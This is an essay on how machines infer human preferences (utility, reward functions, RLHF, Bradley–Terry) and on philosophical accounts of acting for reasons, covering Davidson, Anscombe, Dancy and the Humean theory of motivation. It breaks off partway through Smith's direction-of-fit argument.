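# Reasons and preferences: what a machine must represent to understand why people act

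## Preferences and how machines infer them

A preference is a comparative attitude that ranks one option above, below or level with another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict behaviour, and decision theorists ask what makes a set of preferences rational. For some decades, computer scientists have written programs that infer a person's preferences from what she does or says. Such programs belong to value learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants or cares about from her behaviour, judgements or words. Many philosophers hold that a ranking of options leaves out people's reasons, which matter for understanding them. Someone may know that Jill prefers the train to the plane without knowing whether she fears flying or worries about the climate.

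### What "preference" can mean

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) criticises how AI researchers use the notion of preference and distinguishes three meanings of "she prefers x to y". It may mean that she is disposed to choose x over y, that she likes x more, or that she judges x better, all things considered. The three can conflict in one person at the same moment. For example, a man on a diet may like the cake more, judge the fruit to be the better choice, and take the cake.

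The philosopher of economics Hausman (2012) draws similar distinctions in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*. His dog prefers ground beef to dry food in the sense of enjoying it more, whereas a waiter who asks whether Jill would prefer soup or salad only wants to know which she chooses. Hausman also lists "favouring", as when a university gives some applicants preference without liking them better or thinking them superior. A politician who prefers one policy to another is making a comparative evaluation, which can be partial, meaning that it ranks the policies by one criterion. Hausman imagines Margaret Thatcher objecting to state health care on ideological grounds but seeing political reasons to strengthen the National Health Service. To reach a total comparative evaluation, she must resolve that conflict and rank the policies by every consideration she judges relevant.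 Hausman argues that preferences in economics mostly are, and should be, total comparative evaluations. If he is right, people have already weighed the relevant considerations by the time they have a preference, and the preference records only the result.

A more austere view defines preferences by choice alone, without mentioning the mind. The economist Paul Samuelson proposed this in 1938, and it is the root of the idea of revealed preference, a preference ascribed to someone solely on the basis of what they choose. Economists have largely not gone that far, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006). One difficulty is that choices also depend on beliefs. A diner who prefers the soup but wrongly thinks it has run out will order the salad. Hausman, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2024), calls revealed preference theory completely untenable.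 Not everyone accepts Hausman's alternative. Erik Angner, in *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), argues that economics needs no explicit definition of preference. The dispute matters in practice because an engineer who records people's choices and then describes them as what people value has switched from one sense of "preference" to another, and needs to justify the switch.

### Utility and reward

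A utility function represents a preference ranking by assigning numbers to outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.6, and she assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 5 to staying dry but carrying the umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Taking the umbrella keeps her dry but leaves her carrying it whatever the weather, so its expected utility is 5. Leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Under expected utility theory, she should choose the act with the higher expected utility, which is taking the umbrella.

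Changing the utilities from 10, 5 and 0 to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the advice changes to leaving it. The relative sizes of the gaps between utilities therefore contain information that the order alone does not. Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, never changes the advice, so the choice of zero and unit is arbitrary.

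For Bentham and other classical utilitarians, utility measured pleasure, so a person preferred x because x gave her more pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, and economists came to treat preferences as basic and utility numbers as a summary of them.

A representation theorem justifies the summary. The best known, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, concerns preferences over lotteries, that is, over prizes with given probabilities. It assumes that the preferences obey certain axioms, including completeness (for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent) and transitivity (if she ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, she ranks A at least as high as C). It follows that there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another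 exactly when its expected utility is higher, and that this function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

It does not prove that anything in the agent's head corresponds to the function. Even if we can represent her as having these utilities, we need a further premise to conclude that she has them. The encyclopedia's entry calls this premise the Reality Condition and reports that it is controversial. Critics such as Lyle Zynda point out that we can also represent the same agent quite differently, as someone who fails to maximise expected utility and whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability. A defender can stipulate that having certain utilities just is having the corresponding preferences, but then "she took the umbrella because taking it had the higher utility" adds little to saying that she preferred to take it.

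Machine learning researchers more often use a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions, and model the agent as maximising the sum of these numbers over time. For a sequence ξ of states s and actions a, the utility is U(ξ) = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T). This suits a machine that decides step by step, but it limits what the numbers can express, since each reward depends only on the current state and action. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a reward function cannot easily represent promise-keeping, which depends on what the agent said earlier, unless the description of the state includes the relevant history. They also complain that researchers use "reward" variously to mean what is desirable in itself, what is useful as a means, and a biological signal that drives learning.

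### From choices back to preferences

People do not always choose the option they rank highest, so programs that infer preferences need a model that allows for error. The usual one, Boltzmann rationality, gives the probability of a choice c as

P(c) ∝ exp(β E[U(c)])

where E[U(c)] is the expected utility of c, and β is a number that sets how reliably the person picks the better option. With two options the formula depends only on the difference between their expected utilities. For the walker with expected utilities of 5 and 4, the probability that she takes the umbrella is 1 / (1 + exp(−β)). At β = 0 this is 0.5, and she may as well toss a coin. At β = 1 it is about 0.73, at β = 5 about 0.99, and as β grows without limit she never errs.

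A learner works backwards from choices to utilities. Suppose a program takes β to be 1 but does not know which of the two sets of utilities above is the walker's. The probability that she takes the umbrella is 0.73 under the first set (10, 5, 0) and 0.40 under the second (8, 4, 2). If the program initially gives each set a probability of 50 per cent and then observes her take the umbrella once, it should raise the probability of the first set to about 65 per cent. After three such days, that probability should be about 86 per cent.

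Inverse reinforcement learning applies this reasoning to long stretches of behaviour. The data are records of states and actions, such as the routes a driver took through a city. The program tries out a reward function, computes how probable the recorded routes would be if the driver roughly maximised it, and revises the function to make them more probable. It can then use the reward function to plan in places the driver never visited. The result depends heavily on the assumption that departures from the best course are random. Human errors are often systematic. For example, people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge small probabilities. A program that lacks a model of such errors will treat some of them as preferences. Even error-free behaviour fits more than one reward function.

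Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies the same model to stated comparisons. As *RLNVR* (2025) describes, developers usually train a language model to imitate human demonstrations, then train a second model (the reward model) on human comparisons, and finally adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the reward model. For each comparison, an annotator reads a question with two candidate answers and picks one. The reward model gives the answers scores r₁ and r₂, and developers commonly set the probability that the annotator picks the first at 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))). This is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the umbrella formula with scores in place of expected utilities and β set to 1. Developers ask for comparisons because people are better at comparing two options than at giving absolute scores. A variant, direct preference optimisation, adjusts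 the language model from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Both methods typically start from the same kind of record, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) writes as a triple of the input, the winning response and the losing response. If one annotator picks an answer because it is accurate and another picks it because it is polite, their triples are identical.

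Developers still use comparison data to train language models, but these data no longer supply the whole training signal. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026) treats well-chosen preference data as instrumental to how well RLHF works, and notes that they are expensive to collect. One experiment in *Shrinking the Variance* (2025) used a reward model trained on 700,000 preference pairs. For mathematics and code, however, developers now often use verifiable rewards, where a rule checks the model's output against a reference answer; *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) compares the two approaches. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer method in which a language model judges each answer against a rubric of explicit criteria. A rubric is closer to a list of reasons than a simple choice between two answers is,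 because it lists what counts in an answer's favour, but developers then combine the judgements into a single number.

RLHF can also be run without using human labels directly. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, ends with an RLHF stage that uses 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset but not the annotators' choices. An existing reward model scores every answer instead. In other cases, language models generate some of the preferences themselves, as Li (2026) notes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. One open recipe is weak evidence about practice at the largest laboratories, but it shows that "trained on human preferences" can describe training in which several steps separate a person's judgment from the reward score.

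### The preferentist position

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the name "preferentist" to the outlook behind these methods, and state it as four theses:

1. People's behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of their preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
2. Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and engineers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
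3. An AI system aligned with one person acts so as to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
4. An AI system aligned with many people acts so as to satisfy their aggregate preferences as far as possible.

They present the theses as a cluster rather than a single theory, though they think most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. Someone can doubt that a machine should maximise anybody's preferences and still think preferences describe people well.

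The description of people is the part that bears on reasons. Some of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' objections to it come from psychology, and a defender can answer many of these with a better model of human error. Their deeper objection is that human motivation is "not entirely reducible to bare preferences or utility functions". They argue that a preference ranks two options without showing why the person ranks them that way. A learner that doesn't know why is unlikely to predict how she would rank options it has never seen her face, at least in ways she would endorse. It should therefore model the reasons and values from which people construct their preferences, including thick concepts, such as honest or cruel, which both describe and evaluate.

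The two annotators support this argument, since they would disagree when choosing between an accurate but rude answer and a polite but mistaken one. One possible reply is that this comparison would itself reveal how they differ, without anyone mentioning a reason. So the argument is strongest when data are scarce or the new case is far from the old ones, and weaker when a learner can ask for as many comparisons as it likes. The word "entirely" also limits the claim, since the reasons these critics have in mind may include desires.

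The preference model has considerable advantages, and its critics grant some of them. A complete list of someone's comparisons between possible futures would be enormous and would give little guidance in a new situation, whereas a well-designed utility or reward function summarizes the comparisons in a form a machine can store and compute with. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want any replacement to keep this compactness. The model also makes definite, testable claims, because its axioms rule out certain patterns of choice and its noisy version assigns a probability to each option. Some tests count against it. Li cites work by Cettolin and Riedl in which about half of the participants chose in ways inconsistent with standard models of rational preference.

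Decision theory's neutrality may matter most to people who build machines for a wide public. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains, the theory sets aside the question of which values and preferences are appropriate. It does not require anyone to be selfish, and a utility function can represent a person who prefers giving to charity over lavish dinners as readily as it represents a glutton. An engineer who uses the theory need not decide what people ought to want. Talk of reasons is harder to keep neutral, because saying that someone acted for a reason implies that she saw something in favour of what she did, and this naturally raises the question of whether she was right.

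A motivating reason is a consideration that an agent takes to favour an action and acts in light of. The walker's reason might be that it will probably rain. Supporters of the preference model can accept that people have motivating reasons. Philosophers often treat a partial preference, such as a ranking of building designs by cost alone or by beauty alone, as representing one of a person's reasons, and on that approach reasons might turn out to be more preferences. Any attempt to teach machines about reasons has to face three questions. The first is what makes a consideration someone's reason and how citing it explains what she did. The second, which depends on the first, is whether reasons are themselves preferences. The third is what a machine would have to represent and observe to learn a person's reasons as well as her rankings.

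## What it is to act for a reason

People who ask for the reason someone did something may want to know whether anything counted in favour of doing it, what the person had in mind when they did it, or why it happened. These questions can have different answers, so the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016), which Maria Alvarez and Jonathan Way revised in 2024, distinguishes normative, motivating and explanatory reasons.

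### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

A normative reason is a consideration that in fact counts in favour of an action. If a tax on sugary drinks would reduce child obesity, that is a normative reason for a Chancellor to introduce one, even if nobody at the Treasury knows this. If she introduces the tax because of its effect on obesity, the same consideration is also her motivating reason. But she might instead introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax would still reduce obesity, and the public record of her decision might look the same, but obesity would have had nothing to do with why she acted.

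An explanatory reason is any fact that explains why the agent acted, whether or not she acted in the light of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates how this differs from a motivating reason with Shakespeare's Othello, who kills his wife Desdemona because Iago has tricked him into believing that she is unfaithful. Her supposed infidelity motivates Othello, but it cannot explain the killing, because it never happened. The fact that he believes she is unfaithful explains it. That belief is not what motivates him, since he is thinking about Desdemona when he decides what to do, not about his own state of mind. Nothing justifies the killing, because Desdemona is innocent and infidelity would hardly justify murder anyway.

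Othello's jealousy also helps explain what he does, and people might ordinarily call it his reason. Alvarez and Way use "motivating reason" only for considerations, not for emotions, desires or goals such as becoming rich, and they admit that this usage is partly stipulative. On their usage, the supposed infidelity is Othello's reason both for wanting to kill Desdemona and for killing her. They also point out that naming a single motivating reason is usually a simplification. Someone who hoovers early because she will have no time later must also think that the house needs hoovering today.

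### Whether motivating reasons are mental states

For much of the twentieth century, most philosophers of action held that motivating reasons are mental states of the agent, a view now called psychologism. The usual example is Donald Davidson's 1963 paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). The view has two attractions. Someone who acts for a reason favours some end and has a belief about how to achieve it, and both the favouring and the belief are states of mind. Also, a fact she is unaware of cannot move her. For example, rain will not lead her to take an umbrella unless she believes it is raining or will rain.

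Critics accept both points but deny that psychologism follows. If Jo runs because she is late, she must believe that she is late, but she takes her lateness, not her belief, to favour running. Her belief may be a condition of her acting on that consideration without being the consideration itself.

Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), gave the critics their best-known argument. Set out in steps, it goes as follows:

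1. It must be possible to act for a good reason, so a motivating reason must be the sort of thing that can count in favour of an action.
2. What counts in favour of an action is something that is the case, for instance that the house is on fire.
3. A mental state is a condition that a person is in, and not something that is the case.
4. So if motivating reasons were mental states, nobody could ever act for a good reason.
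5. Therefore motivating reasons are not mental states.

Dancy calls the first premise the normative constraint. It is only the claim that people can act for good reasons, not that they can act for every good reason. Dancy's argument doesn't need the stronger claim, which may be false. Mark Schroeder describes a man named Nate who loves successful surprise parties and hates unsuccessful ones. If a party is waiting for Nate at home, that seems to be a reason for him to go home, but he cannot go home for that reason, because knowing about the party would spoil it. The second premise has wide support too, though a few philosophers deny that normative reasons are facts.

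One way to keep the spirit of psychologism is to say that motivating reasons are facts about the agent's mind. Jo's reason would then be that she believes she is late, and it is true that she believes this. The proposal satisfies the constraint, at least formally, but it misdescribes most actions, because people only occasionally act on facts about their own psychology. The philosopher John Hyman imagines a man who goes to his doctor because he is convinced that the security services are pursuing him. His reason for seeing a doctor is that he has this conviction. If the same belief led him to go into hiding, his reason would instead be that the security services were pursuing him.

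Susanne Mantel replies to Dancy that a motivating reason need not be identical to a normative reason, as long as the *content* of the agent's mental state corresponds to one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reads this in two ways. If the reply means that Jo is motivated by what she believes, it satisfies the constraint but abandons psychologism, because what she believes (that she is late) is not a mental state. If it means that a belief with the right content can itself be a good reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia doubts that it engages with Dancy's objection. That may be a little quick. A defender of psychologism could say that to act for a good reason just is to be in a state that represents the reason correctly and to act on that state, in which case the first premise demands too much. But this gives up the simple idea that the consideration that moved someone can be the same one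 that favoured what she did, and psychologism is now a minority view.

### Acting on a false belief

The view that motivating reasons are facts has its own difficulty, because people also act on false beliefs. A case from Bernard Williams can illustrate this, though an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses it for a different dispute, about normative reasons. In the entry's version, a man called Sam orders a gin and tonic. He gets a glass of petrol and ice, but it looks right, and he believes it is gin and tonic.

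Philosophers disagree about whether Sam has a normative reason to drink. Objectivists hold that only the facts matter, so he has none. Perspectivists hold that what he has reason to do depends partly on what he believes, and since his belief is reasonable, he does have one. They point out that drinking would be rational, and that acting rationally seems to mean acting for reasons one has. An objectivist can answer that acting consistently with rational beliefs is enough to make Sam rational.

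Whoever is right, we still have to explain what motivates Sam when he lifts the glass. It cannot be the fact that the glass contains gin, because it doesn't contain gin. Alvarez would say that he acts on a merely apparent reason, something he treats as a reason although it isn't one. Others, including Dancy, say that he does have a motivating reason, which is the false proposition that the glass contains gin. Against this view, Peter Unger observed that remarks like "Sam's reason was that it was gin, but it wasn't gin" sound inconsistent.

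Much of this dispute is about words. Both sides agree on what Sam believed and on what was in the glass, and anyone who knows both will understand why he drank. The substantive part of the dispute is over what is essential to reasons. Falsehoods can't be reasons if reasons must be able to justify or explain actions, but they can be if a reason is anything that can serve as a premise in someone's reasoning. Defining a motivating reason as a consideration that the agent *takes* to favour her action allows false ones.

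Some philosophers think that a person can act on a true belief without being guided by the fact that makes it true. Suppose a woman glances at a stopped clock, concludes that it is five, and leaves for an appointment. By luck, it is five. According to Hyman and others, the fact that it is five does not guide her, because she doesn't know it. Dustin Locke disagrees, and imagines a driver who heads towards a real barn in a region full of convincing fakes. Many philosophers would deny that this driver knows it is a barn, but the fact that it is one still seems to guide him.

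### Davidson's causal account

A motivating reason, whatever sort of thing it is, must be connected with the action somehow. When Davidson wrote in 1963, many of his contemporaries were convinced that the connection could not be causal. *Reasons, actions, and the will* recounts that they did not take "Gilbert knelt because he had decided to propose to Gertrude" to mean that Gilbert's decision was a cause of his kneeling. Davidson did more than anyone to overturn that consensus.

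He first defines a primary reason. An agent's primary reason for an action, under a given description, is a pro-attitude towards actions with a certain property, together with a belief that the action, under that description, has that property. The term "pro-attitude" is deliberately broad and covers wants, urges, moral views, aesthetic principles, social conventions and passing fancies. For example, someone's primary reason for taking an umbrella might be that she wants to do whatever will keep her dry and believes that taking the umbrella will. People seldom mention both the attitude and the belief, because either one usually makes the other obvious.

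The clause about descriptions is needed because someone can have a reason for an action under one description but not under another. In Davidson's example, he flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler that he is home. He counts this as one action with four descriptions. His wanting to turn on the light is his reason for flipping the switch, but he has no reason for alerting the prowler. So anyone asking for a person's reason must describe what she did in a way she would recognise.

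Someone can have a primary reason to do something, and do it, but not because of that reason. The early hooverer may know that the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, and may quite like the idea, but still be hoovering only because she is short of time. Davidson raised this point against opponents who held that a reason explains an action by fitting it into an intelligible pattern. A. I. Melden's example was a driver who raises his arm as he approaches a turn. He knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how one signals, so we understand the movement as a signal. Davidson replies that all of this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason, so fitting the pattern does not establish why he raised it.

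Davidson's answer is that a primary reason is the cause of the action. When a man exercises *because* he wants to lose weight, his desire and his belief that exercise will help cause him to exercise. They do not cause it when he exercises and merely happens to want to lose weight. Davidson argues for this view, without claiming to prove it, on the grounds that causation gives the word "because" a meaning and that nobody had offered a satisfactory alternative.

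Davidson spends most of the paper answering objections. One was that attitudes are states, whereas causes are events. He replies that we say a bridge collapsed because of a structural defect, which is a state, and that there is often a suitable event as well, such as a driver noticing his turn coming up. Another objection was that a cause must be logically independent of its effect, and that wanting to turn on the light is not independent of turning it on. He answers that logical connections hold between descriptions, while causation holds between the events described. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is trivially true, but it still reports a case of causation.

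The most interesting objection was that causes seem to require general laws, and there is no law that people always give in to threats. Davidson agrees that there isn't, and adds that rough generalisations about reasons and actions cannot be sharpened into laws that would reliably predict what people do. He denies that this matters for his thesis. A hurricane can cause a catastrophe even though the relevant laws of nature don't use those concepts, and the laws behind a particular action might likewise be neurological or physical. His concession matters, however, for predicting behaviour from a list of someone's reasons. The reason that stands out afterwards was often one consideration among many at the time, and a predictive theory would have to estimate the weight of each.

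### When the right attitudes cause the wrong thing

Acting for a reason requires more than attitudes that cause the action they favour, because how they cause it also matters. Davidson takes an example from Daniel Bennett in which a man shoots at his intended victim and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man wanted the death and his attempt caused it, but it is doubtful that he killed the victim intentionally. David Armstrong suggested adding the requirement that events unfold roughly as the agent had reasoned they would. The example does not meet this requirement, because the man had planned to kill the victim with a bullet.

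Armstrong's repair deals with things that go wrong in the outside world, but Davidson's own example shows that they can also go wrong inside the agent. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and believes that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief so unnerve him that his grip loosens. His pro-attitude and matching belief have caused exactly the movement they favour, and the other man falls as foreseen. Even so, the climber did not let go for a reason, and perhaps did not *do* anything at all.

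Davidson saw that the problem would remain even if the want and belief first had to cause a decision, or a further want, to loosen the climber's hold, because the thought of what he wants to do might also unnerve him. The attitudes have to cause the action "in the right way", and Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out what that way is.

Davidson concluded that the climber example shows only that nobody has managed to define acting for a reason in terms of causes, not that reasons aren't causes. Similarly, it would be hard to define "sunburn" without saying something about how the sun causes it, because the sun can also redden skin by setting fire to a tent, but this doesn't show that sunburn isn't caused by the sun. The lack of a definition is a more serious problem for Davidson than this comparison suggests, because he introduced causation to explain the difference between having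 a reason and acting on it. If his explanation has to include the phrase "in the right way" without saying what that means, part of the difference remains unexplained.

### "Why?", purposes, and seeing something in an action

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) instead begins with what an agent can say about what she is doing. Anscombe holds that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense in which an answer would give a reason for acting. Someone rejects the question if she replies "I didn't know I was doing that", as a man would if asked why he was alerting the prowler. She does not reject it by replying "no particular reason", just as she would not reject the question of how much money she has on her by replying "none".

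Anscombe imagines a man moving the handle of a pump up and down. He moves his arm to pump water, pumps to fill the tank that supplies a house, and fills the tank to poison the people who live there with water he knows is contaminated. Each successive answer to the question "Why?" describes the same action more broadly, and the order of the answers shows what is a means to what. On this view, to learn his reason is to learn where the arm movement belongs in that order. The man himself can know what he is doing without watching himself. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, notes that people who act for a reason typically know the reason in a distinctively first-personal way, and Anscombe put this kind of knowledge at the centre of her account.

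Davidson agrees that a reason explains an action by redescribing it, but thinks this leaves his question open, because we often redescribe things by their causes. To call an injury a burn, for example, is to say what caused it. He also doesn't think that first-personal knowledge rules out causes. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which motive made him do it. (Psychologists have found that people do misreport their reasons, sometimes badly.) If the man can be mistaken, there must be something he is mistaken about, and the obvious candidate is the cause of his action. A follower of Anscombe can reply that such mistakes make sense only if people mostly know what they are doing and why.

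Teleological accounts, which George Wilson and Scott Sehon among others have defended, explain an action by its purpose. On these accounts, saying that someone took an umbrella in order to stay dry states her aim and does not report a cause. Teleologists also face Davidson's challenge, since the early hooverer may know that her hoovering will serve two ends but aim at only one. A natural way to tell which is to ask what she would do if hoovering early served only one of them. If she would wait until evening whenever the inconsiderate neighbour was away, then annoying him was at least part of her aim. A causal theorist will suggest that this is true of her because of the attitudes that produce her behaviour. Teleologists can reply that facts about aims are basic and nothing further needs to make them true. The two sides therefore disagree less about how to find out someone's reason than about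 whether acting for that reason is a matter of causation.

A further view, compatible with any of these accounts, holds that an agent acts for a reason only if she takes the consideration to be a normative reason, that is, to count in favour of what she does. Warren Quinn described a man with a brute disposition to turn on radios. He sees nothing that counts in favour of turning them on, and isn't hoping to hear anything. He seems not to be acting for a reason, and learning of his disposition does not make him intelligible in the way that learning someone's reasons normally does.

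Davidson accepts something like this condition when he writes that, from the agent's point of view, there was "something to be said for the action". But his own definition sits awkwardly with it. He counts as a pro-attitude a man's lifelong yen to drink a can of paint, even if the man never believes, at the moment of yielding included, that drinking it would be worth doing. It is unclear what this man sees in the paint that Quinn's man does not see in the radios. (Whether every action for a reason needs a desire behind it is a further question.)

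The condition has well-known counterexamples. People shout at household appliances in anger without thinking that it will do any good. Milton's Satan seems to pursue evil because it is evil. Animals and small children may act for reasons without having any concept of a reason. Defenders answer that an action can *seem* good to someone who doesn't believe that it is, much as a stick in water looks bent to someone who knows that it is straight. They also say that Satan may see some good in rebellion, though not moral good. Kieran Setiya objects on different grounds. He thinks that the main task for a theory of acting for reasons is to explain how we know what we are doing, and that it can do this without supposing that agents see their actions as good.

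Someone who acts on a good reason can miss what makes it good. Julia Markovits imagines a person who runs into a burning house because she can help a trapped child escape, but this consideration moves her only because she expects praise and a reward. Her motivating reason, that she can save the child, is also a normative reason, yet she is not responding to the value of the child's life. Some philosophers say she lacks the right desire, a concern for the child for the child's own sake. Others say she doesn't grasp why the child's danger is a reason. On either view, citing the consideration she acted on leaves out something that would affect what she did if nobody were watching.

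### Weakness of will

In the cases so far, the agent did what she thought her reasons favoured. But people sometimes act on one reason while recognising that another is better. Davidson calls an action weak-willed (or "incontinent") if the agent does it intentionally while believing that an alternative is open to her and judging that, all things considered, the alternative would be better.

In his example, he acts against his own judgment out of a sense of duty, whereas in the usual story appetite defeats duty. He has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He reasons that his teeth are strong, that missing one night won't matter much, and that getting up will spoil his calm and perhaps his sleep, so he judges that it would be better to stay in bed. But the feeling that he ought to brush is too strong, and he gets up and brushes his teeth.

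The difficulty is that such actions seem to conflict with two principles that are hard to give up:

1. If an agent wants to do x more than she wants to do y, and believes herself free to do either, then she will intentionally do x if she does either intentionally.
2. If an agent judges that it would be better to do x than y, then she wants to do x more than y.

Together these principles imply that nobody who believes herself free to take either course ever intentionally takes the one she judges worse. They link two senses of "prefer", judging better and choosing, that differed in the man on a diet, who judged the fruit better but took the cake. Some philosophers reject the second principle, since people plainly do not always want to do what they think they ought. Others say that a weak-willed agent is overcome by passion and does not really act freely. The philosopher J. L. Austin thought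 this confused giving in to temptation with losing control. He was very partial to ice cream, and could imagine giving in to temptation by taking two portions at High Table when there was only one for each person, but doing so calmly and without snatching.

Davidson keeps both principles and argues that they do not conflict with weakness of will. He starts with an analogy to weather forecasting. A falling barometer makes rain probable, and a red sky at night makes it improbable. If we read these as "if the barometer falls, it will almost certainly rain" and "if the sky is red at night, it almost certainly won't", then on an evening with both we reach contradictory conclusions. The mistake is to detach the conclusion from the evidence. We should say only that the barometer is evidence for rain and the red sky is evidence against it, since these two claims are compatible.

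He treats practical judgements in the same way. A judgement about reasons has the form

pf(a is better than b, r)

which means that the consideration r supports, so far as it goes, the claim that a is better than b. ("Pf" stands for *prima facie*.) The judgement that a is better than b all things considered has this form too, with r standing for everything the agent considers relevant. It is therefore still conditional, and does not logically contradict the outright judgement that b is better than a. According to Davidson, intentional action goes with the outright judgement. The toothbrusher holds that everything he knows, taken together, supports staying in bed, and he judges outright that it is better to get up. Both principles concern outright judgements, so neither is broken.

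The toothbrusher is still irrational. Davidson says that he violates a principle of continence, which requires us to perform the action we judge best on the basis of all the available relevant reasons. This principle resembles the rule that we should believe the hypothesis supported by the total evidence. The toothbrusher has a reason to brush his teeth, but no reason to let it prevail over his better reason for staying in bed. Davidson can also explain how this happens, because he holds that reasons are causes, and the reason with the most causal force need not be the one the agent considers strongest.

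Davidson's solution requires the toothbrusher to judge outright that getting up is better, but someone who trudges to the bathroom muttering that this is stupid does not seem to have made that judgement. If he hasn't, the second principle is false after all. Davidson's description of the problem is still useful to those who reject his solution. Weak-willed actions are intentional, and people do them for reasons, so a model that treats them as random error misdescribes them.

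### Reasons that the agent overrides

A person can also be right to consider a reason that she does not act on. Suppose someone thinks of a joke. Its funniness is a reason to tell it, and the embarrassment it will cause a guest is a reason not to. If she decides that the embarrassment matters more and keeps quiet, her motivating reason is that the joke would embarrass the guest. The funniness did not motivate her silence, but it remains a reason to tell the joke, though she has judged it the weaker one.

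The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar case in which the agent goes ahead. The early hooverer knows that the noise will also disturb a second, very considerate neighbour. She takes this as a reason not to hoover, decides that it isn't strong enough, and hoovers. She doesn't act *for* that reason, since it was a reason against hoovering. Yet if she gave it some weight, it arguably guided her in some way.

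Davidson's primary reasons do not capture this. A primary reason pairs one pro-attitude with one belief and shows what counted in favour of the action, and Davidson himself says that this is not a model of how people weigh competing reasons. A proper description of the hooverer has to include what she counted against hoovering and roughly how much she thought it mattered. This may not show that morning, because a woman who gave the considerate neighbour no thought would hoover at the same hour. But if the neighbour were ill, the woman who had weighed the disturbance might well decide to wait, while the other would hoover as usual.

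## Whether all motivation comes from desire

The hooverer who takes her considerate neighbour into account believes that the noise will disturb him. Humeans, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, hold that this belief could not make her hesitate unless she also wanted something, such as the neighbour's peace and quiet. Their opponents think that seeing the disturbance as a reason may be enough. If Humeans are right, considerations motivate people only in combination with desires. Since desires resemble preferences, that may seem to bring us closer to describing people by their preferences alone.

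### What the Humean theory claims

According to the Humean theory of motivation, every action comes from a desire and a belief about how to satisfy that desire, and belief alone never moves anyone to act. Davidson's primary reasons have this form. The best-known modern defence of the theory is Michael Smith's *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). Smith holds that a state R is an agent's motivating reason to φ if and only if, for some ψ, R consists of a suitably related desire to ψ and a belief that she would ψ if she were to φ. For the walker, φ is taking the umbrella and ψ is staying dry.

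Smith uses "motivating reason" here for a pair of mental states, not for the consideration that it will probably rain. The difference is largely verbal, because a Humean can agree that the walker acts in light of the coming rain. The Humean denies only that the prospect of rain could move someone who wanted nothing that rain would spoil.

People often confuse this theory with a claim about *normative* reasons, that nobody has a reason to do something unless it serves her desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) introduces the issue with Max and Caroline, who are wondering whether to have dinner at a restaurant with enormous onion rings and terrible parking. The onion rings give each of them some motivation to go, and the parking gives each some motivation not to. Internalists about reasons think that normative reasons always bear some such relation to motivation, and externalists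 deny it. On Smith's reading in *Ethics and the A Priori*, Bernard Williams held that we have a reason to do what accords with our *idealised* desires. For example, a man about to drink petrol wants to drink what is in his glass, but he wouldn't if he knew what it was.

A Humean about motivation can reject the claim that people's reasons vary with what they want, as Smith does. In 2024, Smith still thought Hume was right about motivation but combined this with moral rationalism, the view that moral requirements are requirements of reason. Conversely, the 1988 dissertation *'Humean' Rationality, Morality, and Reasons for Action* defends a preference-based view of practical reason but denies that this view presupposes a desire among the causes of every action.

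Hume also famously said that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. Paulus Esterhazy's *Reasons for Action* (2013) describes the corresponding Humean doctrine as the view that reason cannot criticise our ends unless they result from mistakes about causes or means. This doctrine does not follow from the theory of motivation either. If a man starves himself because he wants to be thinner than is healthy, we can explain his behaviour by that desire and still think the desire irrational.

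### Smith's argument from direction of fit

Smith's argument relies on a contrast that philosophers usually trace to Anscombe's *Intention*. A man goes round a shop with a list, and a detective follows him, writing down what he buys. If butter is on the man's list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the detective's record. Beliefs are like the detective's record because they are supposed to fit the world, whereas desires are like the shopper's list because the world is supposed to fit them. In Petersson's version, beliefs provide the map for a journey and desires set the destination.

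The argument then runs as follows:

1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire something.
4. So to have a motivating reason is, among other things, to desire something.

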